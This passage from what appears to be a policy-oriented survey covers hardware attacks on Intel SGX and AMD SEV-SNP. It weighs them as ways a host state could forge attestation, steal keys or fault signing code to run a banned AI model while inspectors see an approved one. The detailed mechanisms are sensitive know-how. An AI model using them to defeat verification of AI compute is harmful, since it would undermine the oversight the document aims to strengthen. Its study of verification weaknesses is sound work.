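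A host state that had declared 10,000 servers could extract a key from one and sign reports for all of them, and the signatures would look as if they came from different machines. Van Schaik and colleagues describe the same problem in Town Crier, a service that feeds outside data to blockchains. Town Crier planned to guard against a compromised enclave by running several copies, but an attacker with one key could have impersonated a majority of them. Intel also offered a mode in which signatures from the same machine could be linked, and recommended it by default. Inspectors using that mode could notice that thousands of supposedly separate servers were signing with the same key.

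The group scheme let Intel revoke a key in several ways. If Intel had a copy of the stolen key, it could put the key on a list, and verifiers would reject signatures made with it. If Intel had only a suspicious signature, it could list that instead, and every machine would have to prove that it was not the signer. As a last resort, Intel could revoke the whole group, including the honest machines. The first two methods required somebody to find the stolen key or recognise a forgery.

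After these attacks, Intel relied on a broader remedy that did not require identifying the attacker. Each microcode fix raised the processor's security version number. Patched machines received new attestation keys, and Intel's server flagged signatures made with the old ones. An attacker could not simply revert to the vulnerable microcode to steal the new secrets because, as Chen and colleagues explain, SGX ties sealing keys to the microcode version. AMD does much the same with its signing keys.

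This remedy works only once the flaw is public. Two research teams discovered Foreshadow independently and reported it to Intel 20 days apart in January 2018, so a state laboratory could quite plausibly have found it too. Van Bulck and colleagues thought a victim was unlikely to be able to detect the attack afterwards, because it leaves nothing in typical logs and an attacker with full control of the machine can edit them. When such a flaw becomes public, inspectors therefore have to doubt the reports they have already accepted from the affected machines as well as any new ones.

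Intel has since retired the group-signature service. Its current process for servers gives each machine its own certificate, so an attacker can no longer use a key stolen from one server to impersonate thousands. But Foreshadow and SGAxe are software attacks, so a host that had one working could run it on every server it owned without opening the cases or buying equipment that an inspector might find.

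### Skyfall and AMD's confidential virtual machines

Van Bulck and colleagues knew of no AMD or Arm processors affected by Foreshadow. But in July 2025, AMD disclosed similar flaws in its own processors, called the Transient Scheduler Attacks, which leak data through the timing of instructions. In November 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall, which uses these flaws against SEV-SNP.

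AMD's innermost cache can store an item in one of several places. To save time, the processor predicts the place from a short hash of the item's address before checking the full address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly read the wrong data. The earlier attacks used hashes of virtual addresses. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor also computes hashes for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore choose a virtual address whose hash matches the one for data it is not allowed to reach.

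The attacker still needs the secret to be in the cache. When a hypervisor starts or resumes a confidential virtual machine, the processor loads the register values it saved earlier. If the hypervisor deliberately makes the start fail, part of this saved state is already in the cache, and the processor skips the usual cleanup. The hypervisor keeps control of the processor and can read what was left behind.

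According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test machine. To get the key, the researchers altered the virtual machine's operating system to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could use single-stepping to reach the same moment. Skyfall's access to the virtual machine's ordinary memory is much more restricted. AMD's fix again relies on microcode, which AMD dated August 2026, and on firmware that server makers have to distribute.

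Skyfall reads data but does not change it, and the team did not obtain an AMD attestation key. A host could still use Skyfall to steal other keys, such as the one a monitoring program uses to sign its log of approved models. The team also recovered decrypted microcode updates, which AMD normally keeps secret. A state could study them to learn how AMD repaired earlier flaws and whether the repairs had gaps.

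### Whether new processors solve the problem

One can reasonably argue that these leaks are ordinary bugs that manufacturers can remove one by one. The discoverers of Foreshadow took roughly this view in a passage quoted by Anjuna, a company that sells software for SGX. They said they had exploited an "implementation bug" and that the architecture of SGX was still as valuable as before. Intel fixed Foreshadow in silicon, so later processors do not need microcode to stop it.

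However, redesigns have removed particular flaws without preventing new ones. The processor that van Schaik and colleagues attacked was one of those later models, with hardware fixes for Foreshadow, for the original Meltdown attack on ordinary computers and for the first buffer leaks. Intel considered it safe to leave hyperthreading on because of these fixes, but the researchers used hyperthreading in their attack. ÆPIC Leak then affected an even newer design. Downfall did not affect Intel's latest server processors at the time, but it did affect the previous generation.

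Inspectors can check for microcode fixes through attestation, but these fixes do not change the underlying hardware, so the same data may still leak by another path. Skyfall found such gaps in AMD's fixes for the Transient Scheduler Attacks. When a fix slows the processor substantially, as with Downfall, the host has a legitimate reason to resist installing it, which would make a refusal harder to interpret.

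Attacks that steer the processor's predictions may be the hardest to eliminate, because processors need to make predictions to run fast. *Virtual-machine escape* (Root, 2025) describes one from ETH Zurich that worked on Zen 5, then AMD's newest design. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports another that targets software that generates code as it runs, such as web browsers and parts of operating systems. Neither attack was shown to steal data from an enclave, and the first lets a virtual machine spy on its host, whereas a treaty violator would need the host to spy on the virtual machine. But both show that manufacturers were still finding it difficult to isolate predictions eight years after SgxPectre.

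Keeping the most valuable key away from the main processor, as AMD does, is more dependable. Schwarz and Gruss point out that an attacker can use leaks like these only if it shares the leaking component with its victim, so a leak from the main processor's caches does not directly expose AMD's attestation key. Inspectors' own programs would not have this protection, because they have to run on the main processor.

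## Attacks on AMD's encrypted virtual machines

AMD's attestation key is stored in a security processor, a small Arm core on the same chip as the main cores, with its own memory and firmware. The security processor also manages the encryption keys for confidential virtual machines and sets up the table that records who owns each page of memory. An attacker who can feed the security processor false data, or run code on it, can break most of the protections AMD promises. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers published software attacks of both kinds on SEV-SNP, AMD's current design.

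Three generations of AMD's EPYC server processors support SEV-SNP: Zen 3 (also called Milan), Zen 4 and Zen 5. Few of the attacks below have been tried on all three.

### How AMD arrived at SEV-SNP

The first version, SEV, encrypted a virtual machine's memory but not its registers, which hold the values the processor is working on. Whenever the hypervisor took over the processor, it could read and change them. In 2017, Hetzelt and Buhren described attacks that used this weakness. SEV-ES fixed it by encrypting the registers too.

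SEV-ES still did not protect the integrity of memory. A hypervisor could only write junk to an encrypted page, but it could rearrange the pages. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a virtual machine with two functions on separate pages. One checks a password and returns 0 if it is correct, and the other always returns 0. The hypervisor controls the page tables, so it can swap the two pages without decrypting them. The next time the virtual machine tries to check a password, it runs the other function, and any password works.

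AMD responded in SEV-SNP with the ownership table, which it calls the Reverse Map Table. The table records each page's owner and the address at which the owner expects to find the page. If the hypervisor swaps the two pages in the example, the processor detects that the page and address do not match and blocks the access. The hypervisor can make a limited set of changes to the table using a special instruction, and the security processor makes the rest.

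### Watching encrypted memory change

The ownership table stops the hypervisor from writing to encrypted pages but not from reading them. Wilke points out in a dissertation that Intel's SGX and TDX restrict both. Reading encrypted data would be fairly harmless if the encryption gave a different result each time. AMD's encryption mixes in the memory address, so the same data encrypts differently at two addresses but identically each time it is written to the same address.

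The ciphertext side channel lets an attacker who controls the hypervisor infer secrets from encrypted memory without decrypting it. Suppose a program works through a secret key one bit at a time and stores the current bit at a fixed place in memory. If the attacker reads that location after each bit and finds the encrypted values A, B, A and A, the key must start with 1011 or 0100, and the attacker can try both. Constant-time code does not prevent this, because the program still stores different data for different secrets. By single-stepping the virtual machine, the attacker can read the encrypted memory after every instruction.

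In *CipherLeaks* (2021), Li, Zhang and colleagues monitored the memory where the processor saves a virtual machine's encrypted registers each time the hypervisor takes over. Repeated encrypted values there revealed enough to break constant-time encryption software. Later attacks exploited other parts of memory, and *CipherSteal* (2025) recovered the inputs to neural networks.

AMD has since added ciphertext hiding, an optional feature of newer processors that stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. This restricts access but does not change the encryption, so an attacker who taps the wires to the memory chips can still compare encrypted values.

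Where ciphertext hiding is off, mixing the address into the encryption gives limited protection. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) showed that the hypervisor can use AMD's own commands to move a virtual machine's pages. The hardware re-encrypts each page for its new address in the same way every time, so a hypervisor can move two pages to the same address, one after the other, and compare the ciphertexts. If it knows what one page contains, perhaps because it sent that data to the virtual machine, a match reveals the contents of the other. The researchers used such comparisons to recover operating-system memory, keys and passwords.

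### When the processor mishandles its own data

The ownership table controls who may write to a page, but it doesn't stop the processor from losing or misplacing data that the virtual machine itself has written. CacheWarp, an attack published in 2023, exploited an instruction that empties the processor's cache without first saving the contents to memory. For example, a program might have a variable that starts at 0, meaning "access granted", and a password check that changes it to 1 after a wrong password. The 1 goes into the cache first. If the hypervisor empties the cache before the 1 reaches memory, the program later reads the old 0 and lets the attacker in. This violates the freshness that SEV-SNP is supposed to guarantee, meaning that a virtual machine always reads the last value it wrote.

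In January 2026, *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed how an attacker can alter the stack pointer inside a confidential virtual machine. This register marks the current end of the stack, a region of memory where programs keep temporary data and the addresses to which functions should return. AMD's Zen processors have a small unit, the stack engine, that tracks changes to the pointer. When one core runs two programs at once, the processor does not properly separate the unit's state for each program. An attacker can use this to shift the virtual machine's stack pointer, so that it reads the wrong data or continues from the wrong place in its code.

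CacheWarp and StackWarp, like the interrupt attacks Heckler and WeSee, change what the approved program does after the chip has measured it, so a host would not need to steal a key.

AMD usually fixes such flaws with microcode updates, but EntrySign (2025) showed that the processor's check on those updates could be defeated. The processor is meant to load only microcode signed by AMD, but the signature check relied on weak cryptography, so attackers could write their own microcode that passed it. This flaw is extremely serious because microcode also performs the checks on instructions that change the ownership table. Shen and Qin (2026) report in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* that AMD responded to CacheWarp, EntrySign and StackWarp with updates that raise the version number in attestation reports.

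### Corrupting the ownership table at start-up

The ownership table needs 16 bytes for every four-kilobyte page, or 16 gigabytes on a server with four terabytes of memory. That is far too much to store on the processor, so AMD keeps the table in ordinary memory and includes entries that protect the table's own pages. This works well once the table is complete, but while the security processor is still filling it in, something else has to keep the hypervisor out. Schlüter and Shinde call this a catch-22, and they and their colleagues at ETH Zurich have exploited it in several ways.

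RMPocalypse exploited the cache. During start-up, a barrier at the memory controller discards any write to the table from the main cores. But the hypervisor could still place such a write in a cache, where it stayed until the security processor had finished and removed the barrier. The table was then supposed to protect itself, but the main cores check it when software writes to the cache, not when the cache later passes the data to memory, so the waiting write went through unchecked.

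An eight-byte write to the entry that protects the table itself let the researchers change every other entry. *RMPocalypse* (2025), their summary for general readers, reports a success rate of 100%.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD released a fix. The next attack targeted the Infinity Fabric rather than the cache. This network carries data between the parts of an AMD processor, and its routing rules send some addresses to main memory and others to devices such as graphics cards. The motherboard's start-up firmware, which is untrusted in AMD's threat model, sets the rules for devices and should then have them locked.

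Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, modified that firmware to skip the locking step, and found that the security processor did not check whether the step had been done. They could then add a device rule that covered the addresses of the ownership table. When the security processor tried to write to the table, the fabric applied the device rule before the memory rule, and the writes were lost. The security processor completed its start-up normally, and the table kept the contents the hypervisor had given it.

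The researchers used the corrupted ownership table in two ways. For each confidential virtual machine, the security processor keeps a page of records that includes the machine's measurement and a setting that permits debugging. Only the ownership table prevents the hypervisor from overwriting this page. The page is encrypted, but the encryption does not detect changes.

- With debugging on, the hypervisor can ask the security processor to read or change any of the virtual machine's memory. The researchers could not write an encrypted "on" directly, so they overwrote the block that held the setting with arbitrary data. This decrypts to junk, and half the time the junk happens to turn debugging on. Over 1,006 experiments they needed an average of 1.97 tries, and less than two milliseconds.
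- To forge a report, they started a harmless virtual machine, copied its encrypted measurement, and pasted it into the records of a malicious one. The security processor then signed a report that described the harmless program. This worked every time.

A host could use the second method to run a banned model on a server whose attestation report shows the approved one. The signature would be genuine, and the host would not need to see the attestation key. With the first method, the host could start the approved program, pass the inspectors' check and then edit the program in memory. An attestation report shows whether debugging is on, but the researchers changed the setting after the check. Frequent reports may not help much, because a host with this much control could probably restore the original records before each one.

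### Mior

The latest attack in the series, *Mior* (2026), became public that November. It also redirects the security processor's traffic, but to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. According to The Hacker News, the team believes that the security processor reads its entries back to check them, which would reveal any lost writes. The graphics card stored the entries and returned them correctly, so start-up finished without an error even though part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table, was still blank.

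The team then turned on debugging in a virtual machine that had it disabled, and read and changed the machine's memory. This succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In a separate test, a malicious virtual machine produced attestation reports that contained the measurement of a harmless one. Both tests worked even with ciphertext hiding turned on, because the security processor itself was decrypting the memory.

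An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, plus a device such as a graphics card. A thief who has broken into a cloud provider's network might find it difficult to control the firmware. A host state would control both the hypervisor and the firmware from the start, and an AI server already contains graphics cards.

Mior exploits a different flaw from Fabricked, and the fix for Fabricked does not stop it. Two other attacks on the same internal network each had their own cause. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde's *BREAKFAST* tricked the security processor into writing values chosen by the attacker to devices inside the chip. Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026) made the security processor ignore the main cores' caches, so it worked from out-of-date memory. In all these attacks, the security processor ran AMD's genuine firmware but depended on connections that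 untrusted software could reconfigure.

| Attack | Zen 3 | Zen 4 | Zen 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse | Works | Works | Works |
| Fabricked | Not tested, but AMD issued a fix | Not tested, but AMD issued a fix | Works |
| Staleus | No result reported | Works | Works |
| Mior | Not tested, possibly affected | Not tested, possibly affected | Works |

The gaps are mostly due to equipment. The Fabricked and Mior teams needed a motherboard that would accept altered firmware, but had one only for Zen 5. They ran both attacks on one processor model, the EPYC 9135. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), the bulletin on Fabricked, describes the flaw as affecting "some Zen 5-based products" but lists fixes for all three generations, which suggests that the older ones were vulnerable too.

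Intel's TDX must also work with untrusted motherboard firmware. Intel-signed software running on the main cores checks how the firmware has set up the machine. Schlüter and colleagues had hoped to test whether an attack equivalent to Fabricked works on TDX, but gave up because Intel does not document how its processors route memory or check the routing. They note that a Google security review found no such weakness in TDX, and that the reviewers complained about the same lack of information. AMD has published much of its firmware code, so some of the difference between the two companies' records may reflect how easily researchers can study their products.

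A host may also be able to inject code into a virtual machine without tampering with the ownership table. Shen and Qin describe work by Takekoshi and colleagues (2025) on ACPI tables, which a computer's firmware uses to describe its hardware to the operating system. These tables can contain small programs. The host supplies the tables and the launch measurement does not cover them, so a malicious host can use them to run its own code inside the virtual machine's operating system. Inspectors would have to make sure that the approved system ignores or restricts such programs.

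### A signing key for each firmware version

AMD's bulletin on Fabricked gives the minimum firmware version that a patched machine should report. Inspectors can require at least that version, but this is useful only if a machine running older firmware cannot report a newer version.

In SEV and SEV-ES, each chip had one permanent endorsement key, and the firmware version was just a number in the report. In 2019, Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed that an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, use the flaw to run code on the security processor, and extract the key. The attacker could then sign reports that claimed any firmware version. New firmware could not repair the damage, because the key stayed the same.

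SEV-SNP gives each firmware version its own key, derived from a root secret by a chain of hashes. Imagine a toy chip with the root secret 37 and firmware versions 0 to 3. To get from one version's secret to that of the version below, the chip squares the number and keeps the last two digits:

| Firmware version | Calculation | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Root secret | 37 |
| 2 | 37² = 1369 | 69 |
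| 1 | 69² = 4761 | 61 |
| 0 | 61² = 3721 | 21 |

When the toy chip starts with version 1, its firmware receives the number 61. From this it can calculate 21, the secret for version 0. To pass for version 2, it would have to work backwards and find a number whose square ends in 61. The right answer is 69, but 19, 31 and 81 also fit. An attacker could try all four, but the real chain uses 256-bit numbers and a cryptographic hash that nobody knows how to reverse.

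Only the boot ROM, the first code the security processor runs, should ever handle the chip's root secret. The manufacturer builds this code permanently into the silicon. It calculates the secret for the installed version, erases the secrets for newer versions, and blocks access to the root secret until the next restart. The next layers of software continue the process with their own version numbers, from 0 to 255. An attacker who completely controls an old version can therefore sign only reports that identify the software as old.

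Anyone who has the root secret can calculate the key for every version, including versions AMD has not released. AMD also lets cloud providers load their own signing keys, but these are no safer, because the chip receives them over a channel protected by the versioned key.

Researchers first extracted these secrets in 2021 by disturbing the security processor's voltage, which generally requires opening the machine. In May 2026, Shen and Qin's software attack removed that requirement for the Milan generation.

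### MilanLaunchy

The first half of the attack, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the security processor. AMD used to encrypt some of the Milan firmware it distributed. The boot ROM checks AMD's signature on the encrypted file and then decrypts it, but does not check the result. An attacker who can substitute a different decryption key can therefore make a correctly signed file decrypt into something AMD never wrote.

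AMD tried to prevent this in Milan by authenticating the decryption key, but the secret used to do so is identical in every Milan processor. An attacker who extracts it from one chip can use it against all the others.

A wrong decryption key produces junk, but the attacker can keep trying keys until the junk begins with a useful instruction. Choosing the first instruction, which is 32 bits long, takes around 2³² (about four billion) attempts, and Shen and Qin's search usually finished in minutes. Choosing two would take 2⁶⁴ attempts, which is too many to try, but they needed only one. That instruction made the security processor jump to code the researchers had already loaded into its memory in a firmware file. The file had failed its signature check, but the boot ROM had not erased it. The server then started its ordinary operating system without any sign of trouble.

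AMD had disclosed the decryption flaw in 2021 without technical details. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number. Neither step could remove the flaw, because nobody can rewrite a boot ROM after the chip leaves the factory. Milan's boot ROM still accepts the old signed files, so an attacker can reinstall one at any time. The hash chain was supposed to make this harmless, and it did when an attacker used only MilanLaunchy, because the hijacked firmware received only the secret for the lowest version.

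### BadFuse

The second half, BadFuse, builds on this to extract the root secret. Milan stores the secret in fuses, tiny components that a chip can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The hardware prevents later software from reading these fuses, but Shen and Qin discovered that it does not prevent writing to them. They found two ways to use this to recover the secret.

The quicker way uses a set of blank fuses that can hold the fingerprint of a public key. If the fuses hold a fingerprint, the boot ROM trusts that key instead of AMD's. The researchers wrote the fingerprint of their own key into the fuses, signed their own firmware with that key, and gave the firmware the highest possible version number, 255. The boot ROM then released the value at the top of the chain, from which an attacker can calculate all the others.

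The other way recovers the secret one bit at a time. The attacker sets one of the fuses that store it to 1, restarts the server, and looks at the key the chip now derives for its old firmware. If the key has changed, the fuse was 0; otherwise it was already 1. Recovering the whole secret would take 256 restarts, or about 21 hours at five minutes per restart. AMD had designed error checks that could have detected the altered fuses, but they were not switched on.

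Both methods change the chip permanently. By the end of the slower one, every bit of the chip's secret is 1, and the chip can no longer produce the key that AMD certified, though the attacker can still produce it on any computer. An inspector who could start the machine with trusted software and request a signature from the chip itself might discover this, but one who only receives reports over a network would not, because the host would sign them with its copy of the original key.

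A register of declared chips would still limit the damage, but the host could repeat the attack on every Milan server it owned, and firmware updates would not help. Shen and Qin suggest adding write protection for the fuses, enforcing the error checks, and changing how the chip derives its keys. These fixes mostly change hardware or boot ROMs, so they would protect future chips. AMD responded that it did not need to act.

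Shen and Qin carried out the attack on an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor. MilanLaunchy does not work on Zen 4 or Zen 5, where the security processor also checks the firmware after decrypting it. Shen and Qin did not test BadFuse on those generations, because it requires the attacker to already be running code on the security processor. If the fuses in those chips are also writable, another flaw that lets an attacker run code on the security processor could expose the chips' root secrets too. Inspectors can refuse reports from Milan processors, but they would need AMD's help, or their own tests, to find out whether the newer chips have the same weakness.

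## Faults induced through voltage and clock

In fault injection, the attacker runs the chip outside the conditions it was built for, usually by lowering its supply voltage for a fraction of a second, so that even correct code produces a wrong result. This does not require an avoidable design mistake like the one behind BadFuse, which worked because AMD had left some fuses writable.

### Why a chip miscalculates

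A processor works in steps set by a clock. At each tick, small storage cells release their values into circuits that add, multiply or compare them, and other cells store the result at the next tick. The result has to arrive and settle before then. The chip therefore works correctly only if

T ≥ r + d(V) + s

where T is the time between ticks, r is the time a cell takes to release its value, d(V) is the delay through the slowest circuit at voltage V, and s is how long the result must hold steady before a cell can store it.

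At 2 GHz, the ticks are 500 picoseconds apart. Suppose r and s add up to 60 picoseconds and the slowest circuit takes 400, so the result arrives in time, with a total of 460. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, and if the circuit's delay rises to 450, the total becomes 510. The next cell then stores whatever is on the wire at the tick, which may be the wrong bit. The attacker could instead leave the voltage alone and raise the clock to 2.5 GHz, which leaves 400 picoseconds between ticks, less than the 460 needed.

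Chip designers could prevent accidental errors with a generous voltage margin, but power consumption rises with the square of the voltage. *Plundervolt*, by Murdock, Oswald and colleagues, explains that modern processors therefore keep both voltage and clock speed as low as the workload allows and adjust them together. Many processors also let the operating system request changes, so the machine's owner can set a combination that causes errors.

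As the voltage drops, some instructions fail before others. Murdock and colleagues could corrupt multiplications but not additions, probably because a multiplication passes through a longer chain of circuits. An attacker can therefore look for a voltage at which the operating system keeps running but a multiplication in the enclave produces a wrong result.

### A secret key from one wrong signature

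A single wrong result can reveal a key, for example in RSA, a common type of digital signature. The signer picks two secret prime numbers, say 11 and 13, and publishes their product, 143, along with another number, say 7. A valid signature on the message 5 is then a number whose seventh power leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 143. Anyone can check a signature this way, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, only someone who knows them can produce one.

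Most software saves time by calculating the signature in two halves, one for each prime. For the message 5, the half for 11 gives a remainder of 4 and the half for 13 gives 8. The correct signature is 125, the only number below 143 that leaves both remainders.

Now suppose a fault flips one bit in the second half and turns the 8 into a 9. The software combines 4 and 9 and outputs 48. An attacker who sees this number and knows the message can do the following:

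1. Check the signature: 48⁷ leaves a remainder of 126 when divided by 143, so the signature is wrong.
2. Subtract the message: 126 − 5 = 121.
3. Find the largest number that divides both 121 and 143, which is 11.

The difference in step 2 is a multiple of 11 because the half for 11 was correct, but it is not a multiple of 13 because the half for 13 was wrong. The greatest common divisor of the difference and 143 is therefore 11, and computers can find such divisors quickly even for enormous numbers. Dividing 143 by 11 gives the other prime, and the attacker can then calculate the private key.

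AMD's attestation keys use another type of signature, so this calculation would not reveal them. It could reveal an RSA key that the inspectors' own program uses to sign its log.

### Faults from the operating system

CLKSCREW, published in 2017, showed that an attacker could cause such faults without touching the device. According to Murdock and colleagues, it used software to overclock the Arm processor in a Nexus 6 phone. The attackers extracted encryption keys from TrustZone and also bypassed a signature check to run their own program there. VoltJockey did much the same by lowering the voltage, first against TrustZone and later against SGX.

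Plundervolt and V0LTpwn, two attacks made public in 2019, used an undocumented setting that tuning programs rely on to adjust the voltage of Intel processors. Anyone with full control of the operating system could change it. In Plundervolt, Murdock and colleagues lowered the voltage by 100 to 260 millivolts just before the enclave ran and restored it afterwards. The lower voltage caused errors inside the processor, before the results reached memory, so SGX's memory checks did not detect them. The researchers used these errors to recover full keys from Intel's own RSA and AES encryption code running in an enclave.

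*V0LTpwn* (Kenjar, Frassetto and colleagues, 2019) showed that faults can change the path a program takes. The test enclave combined two numbers and checked the result. The check could never fail on a working processor, but at reduced voltage it failed in up to 99% of runs, and the enclave ran code it should never have reached. A host state could try the same attack on a program that checks a model's hash against an approved list, and the enclave's measurement would not change.

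The attacker must set the voltage precisely. As it falls, the processor first makes errors that it detects and corrects, then errors that it doesn't detect, and then the system crashes. Kenjar and colleagues found usable faults only about 5 millivolts above the point where the system became unstable. Results also varied between chips, and between cores on the same chip. When they attacked a standard encryption library in an enclave, the best core on one processor produced a fault in about 96% of attempts. The best core on another did so in about 20%, and some cores produced almost no faults. A host would have to calibrate each machine and tolerate many crashes, but it could do this in private.

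These tests used desktop and laptop processors. Murdock and colleagues also tried one server processor, an older Xeon without SGX, and found that the setting had no effect on its voltage.

### Why Intel's fix does not bind the owner

Murdock and colleagues reported Plundervolt to Intel in June 2019. In December, Intel released updates that locked the voltage to its default (The Hacker News, 2019). *VoltPillager* (Chen, Vasilakis et al., 2020) describes the two parts of the fix. New motherboard firmware turned the voltage control off, and new microcode included the setting in SGX attestation, so that Intel's service returned a warning if the control was still on. The attestation check mattered because two of the three machines tested for *VoltPillager* still allowed undervolting with the latest firmware. Treaty inspectors could reject such machines.

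But the processor's supply voltage comes from a voltage regulator, a separate chip on the motherboard. The processor sends requests to the regulator over three wires. Chen and colleagues discovered that these requests are not authenticated, so the regulator accepts them from anyone who can connect to the wires. They built VoltPillager, a small circuit board that attaches to two of the wires and sends its own requests.

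VoltPillager repeated Plundervolt's attack on RSA in an enclave on a machine with Intel's voltage control disabled. On another machine, it attacked a sample file-encryption enclave that Microsoft distributes. It obtained a useful fault in under 15 seconds and recovered the key after about two minutes of calculation.

The researchers also found that low voltage could delay writes to memory. In one test, an enclave program stored the number 7 and then checked whether it exceeded the permitted maximum of 4. The 7 arrived late, so the check read an older, smaller value and passed. The program then used the 7 and wrote past the limit. Attackers can often use overruns like this to take control of a program. This test lowered the voltage through software on an unpatched laptop, but the researchers had first seen delayed writes with VoltPillager.

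Intel replied that "opening the case and tampering of internal hardware" was outside SGX's threat model, and that it would not address the attack further. PMFault, a 2023 attack included in Kisand and Randmets's overview, showed that the owner may not need to open the case. Many servers have a management chip, a separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. On some motherboards, this chip can also send commands to the voltage regulator, and PMFault used that connection to cause faults in SGX enclaves. The attack bypasses the control that Intel disabled and requires no added equipment, so an inspector who searched the server for extra wires would find none.

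### Glitching AMD's security processor

An attacker who targets an enclave has to disturb the right instruction while keeping the rest of the machine working. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, Buhren and Krachenfels (2021) attacked AMD's security processor during startup, which is easier because a failed attempt requires only a restart.

The security processor's boot ROM loads a public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with a value built into the silicon. If they match, the processor uses the key to check the signatures on the firmware it loads next. The researchers put their own public key on the flash chip, along with firmware they had signed. The boot ROM should have rejected the key because its hash didn't match the built-in value.

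The researchers connected a microcontroller to the wires that control the voltage regulator. It requested a voltage too low for the security processor to work, then requested the normal voltage again before the supply had fully fallen. If this brief drop, called a glitch, came at the right point in the key comparison, the processor accepted the wrong key and ran the researchers' firmware. The microcontroller timed the glitch by monitoring traffic to the flash chip. If firmware loading stopped after a glitch, it restarted the machine and tried again, making about 1,100 attempts an hour.

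The researchers used this method to extract the endorsement keys from one server processor in each of the Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 generations. On Zen 3, which uses AMD's versioned keys, they gave their firmware the highest version number and obtained the secret behind every version's key, as BadFuse later did with software alone. As proof, they signed the title of their paper with the stolen keys, and anyone can verify the signatures with public keys from AMD's servers. AMD acknowledged the findings but declined to make an official statement.

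Treaty inspectors would find this attack harder to detect than BadFuse, which permanently alters the chip's fuses. A glitch can reveal the secret without changing it, so the chip can still produce its certified key if an inspector tests it. The owner can also restore the flash chip's original contents. A host could extract the keys before the treaty began and remove all the equipment before the inspectors arrived.

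As with BadFuse, a host could repeat the attack on every server it owned. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took Buhren and Krachenfels under four hours, and a successful glitch then took about 47 minutes on average. At five hours per processor, 20 such setups running continuously could attack 10,000 processors in about three and a half months. The researchers did some of the tuning by hand, but each processor needed only about half an hour of manual work.

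Two years later, *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) adapted the glitch to AMD's laptop and desktop processors, whose security processor also acts as a trusted platform module, a component that stores secrets such as disk-encryption keys. The researchers extracted a secret unique to the chip, decrypted the module's stored data, and used it to unlock a disk protected by Microsoft's BitLocker. They attached the wires with spring-loaded probes instead of solder, which would leave less for an inspector to find. After the first extraction, they could repeat the attack without the glitch in about 15 minutes by reading the flash chip.

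| Attack | Target | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoltPillager | Intel desktop processor | About $30 | Wrong multiplication in 53 of 60 runs of a test program |
| One Glitch to Rule Them All | AMD server processors, Zen 1 to Zen 3 | About $42 | 0.13% to 0.20% of attempts succeeded, with an average wait of 13.5 to 46.5 minutes |
| faulTPM | AMD laptop and desktop processors, Zen 2 and Zen 3 | About $195 | Two to three hours for the full attack on a new device |

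An attacker needs to succeed only once per chip, so the low success rate of attacks on AMD's server processors understates the risk. Buhren and Krachenfels did not test Zen 4 or Zen 5, because Zen 3 was AMD's newest server design at the time.

### Countermeasures

AMD cannot repair the affected processors with an update, because the flawed comparison is in the boot ROM. Jacob and colleagues expected a fix in the next generation of chips at the earliest. Vendors also have limited reason to hurry because, as Shen and Qin noted in 2026, the standard threat model still generally excludes physical attacks. On the VoltPillager website, Chen, Vasilakis and colleagues (2021) thought Intel was unlikely to release microcode or a new processor generation to prevent their attack.

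VoltPillager and One Glitch both reject the defense of having the processor authenticate its requests to the regulator. An owner could leave the requests alone and tamper with the regulator's output, or replace the regulator altogether.

Glitch detectors are more promising. They monitor the supply voltage inside the chip and stop the processor if it drops suddenly. Smartcards commonly have them, and Jacob and colleagues report that Intel has added detection circuits to its management engine, which has a similar role to AMD's security processor. SGX enclaves run on the main cores, however, so these circuits do not protect their calculations. Intel's ordinary voltage readings update about once a millisecond, which is too slow to catch drops like VoltPillager's, which lasted only tens of microseconds. Buhren and Krachenfels also warn that some glitches may cause errors without triggering a particular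 detector.

Another option is to build the regulator into the processor, which removes the exposed wires. Intel did this in its fourth-generation Core processors and later abandoned it. A built-in regulator still draws its power from outside the processor, so an attacker can disturb that supply. An attacker can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses, which need no connection to the power supply.

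Software can protect itself by repeating important calculations and comparing the results. In the RSA example, the program could check its signature before releasing it, find that 48 gives 126 instead of 5, and discard it. The attacker would then have to corrupt the check as well. Chen and colleagues found it very unlikely that the same fault would occur twice in nearby instructions, though they wanted more tests. Compilers can add much of this duplication automatically. Repeating all of a large AI model's calculations would roughly double the computation needed, so inspectors could more realistically require duplication for the small programs that check hashes and sign logs. Duplication would not protect an attestation key held in the security processor.

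Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small computers, tested such defences in a public contest. It had put glitch detectors and hardware for redundant checks into its RP2350 microcontroller, and it offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip. In January 2025, the company announced that several entrants had succeeded, with methods that included voltage glitches and a laser. The RP2350 is cheap and far simpler than a server processor, so the result is weak evidence about the best protection a large manufacturer could build, but the entrants also had far fewer resources than a state.

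Buhren and Krachenfels also proposed a way to limit the damage from a successful glitch. AMD's versioned keys don't limit it because an attacker can put any version number on their own firmware. If the boot ROM instead derived the key from a hash of the firmware, malicious firmware would receive a different key, one that AMD had never certified. The attacker would probably need a second glitch to corrupt the hashing or read the root secret directly. However, every firmware change, even one unrelated to security, would produce a new key. That would be inconvenient for a cloud company, but inspectors might welcome it because they would want to approve each firmware change anyway.

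## Devices placed on the memory bus

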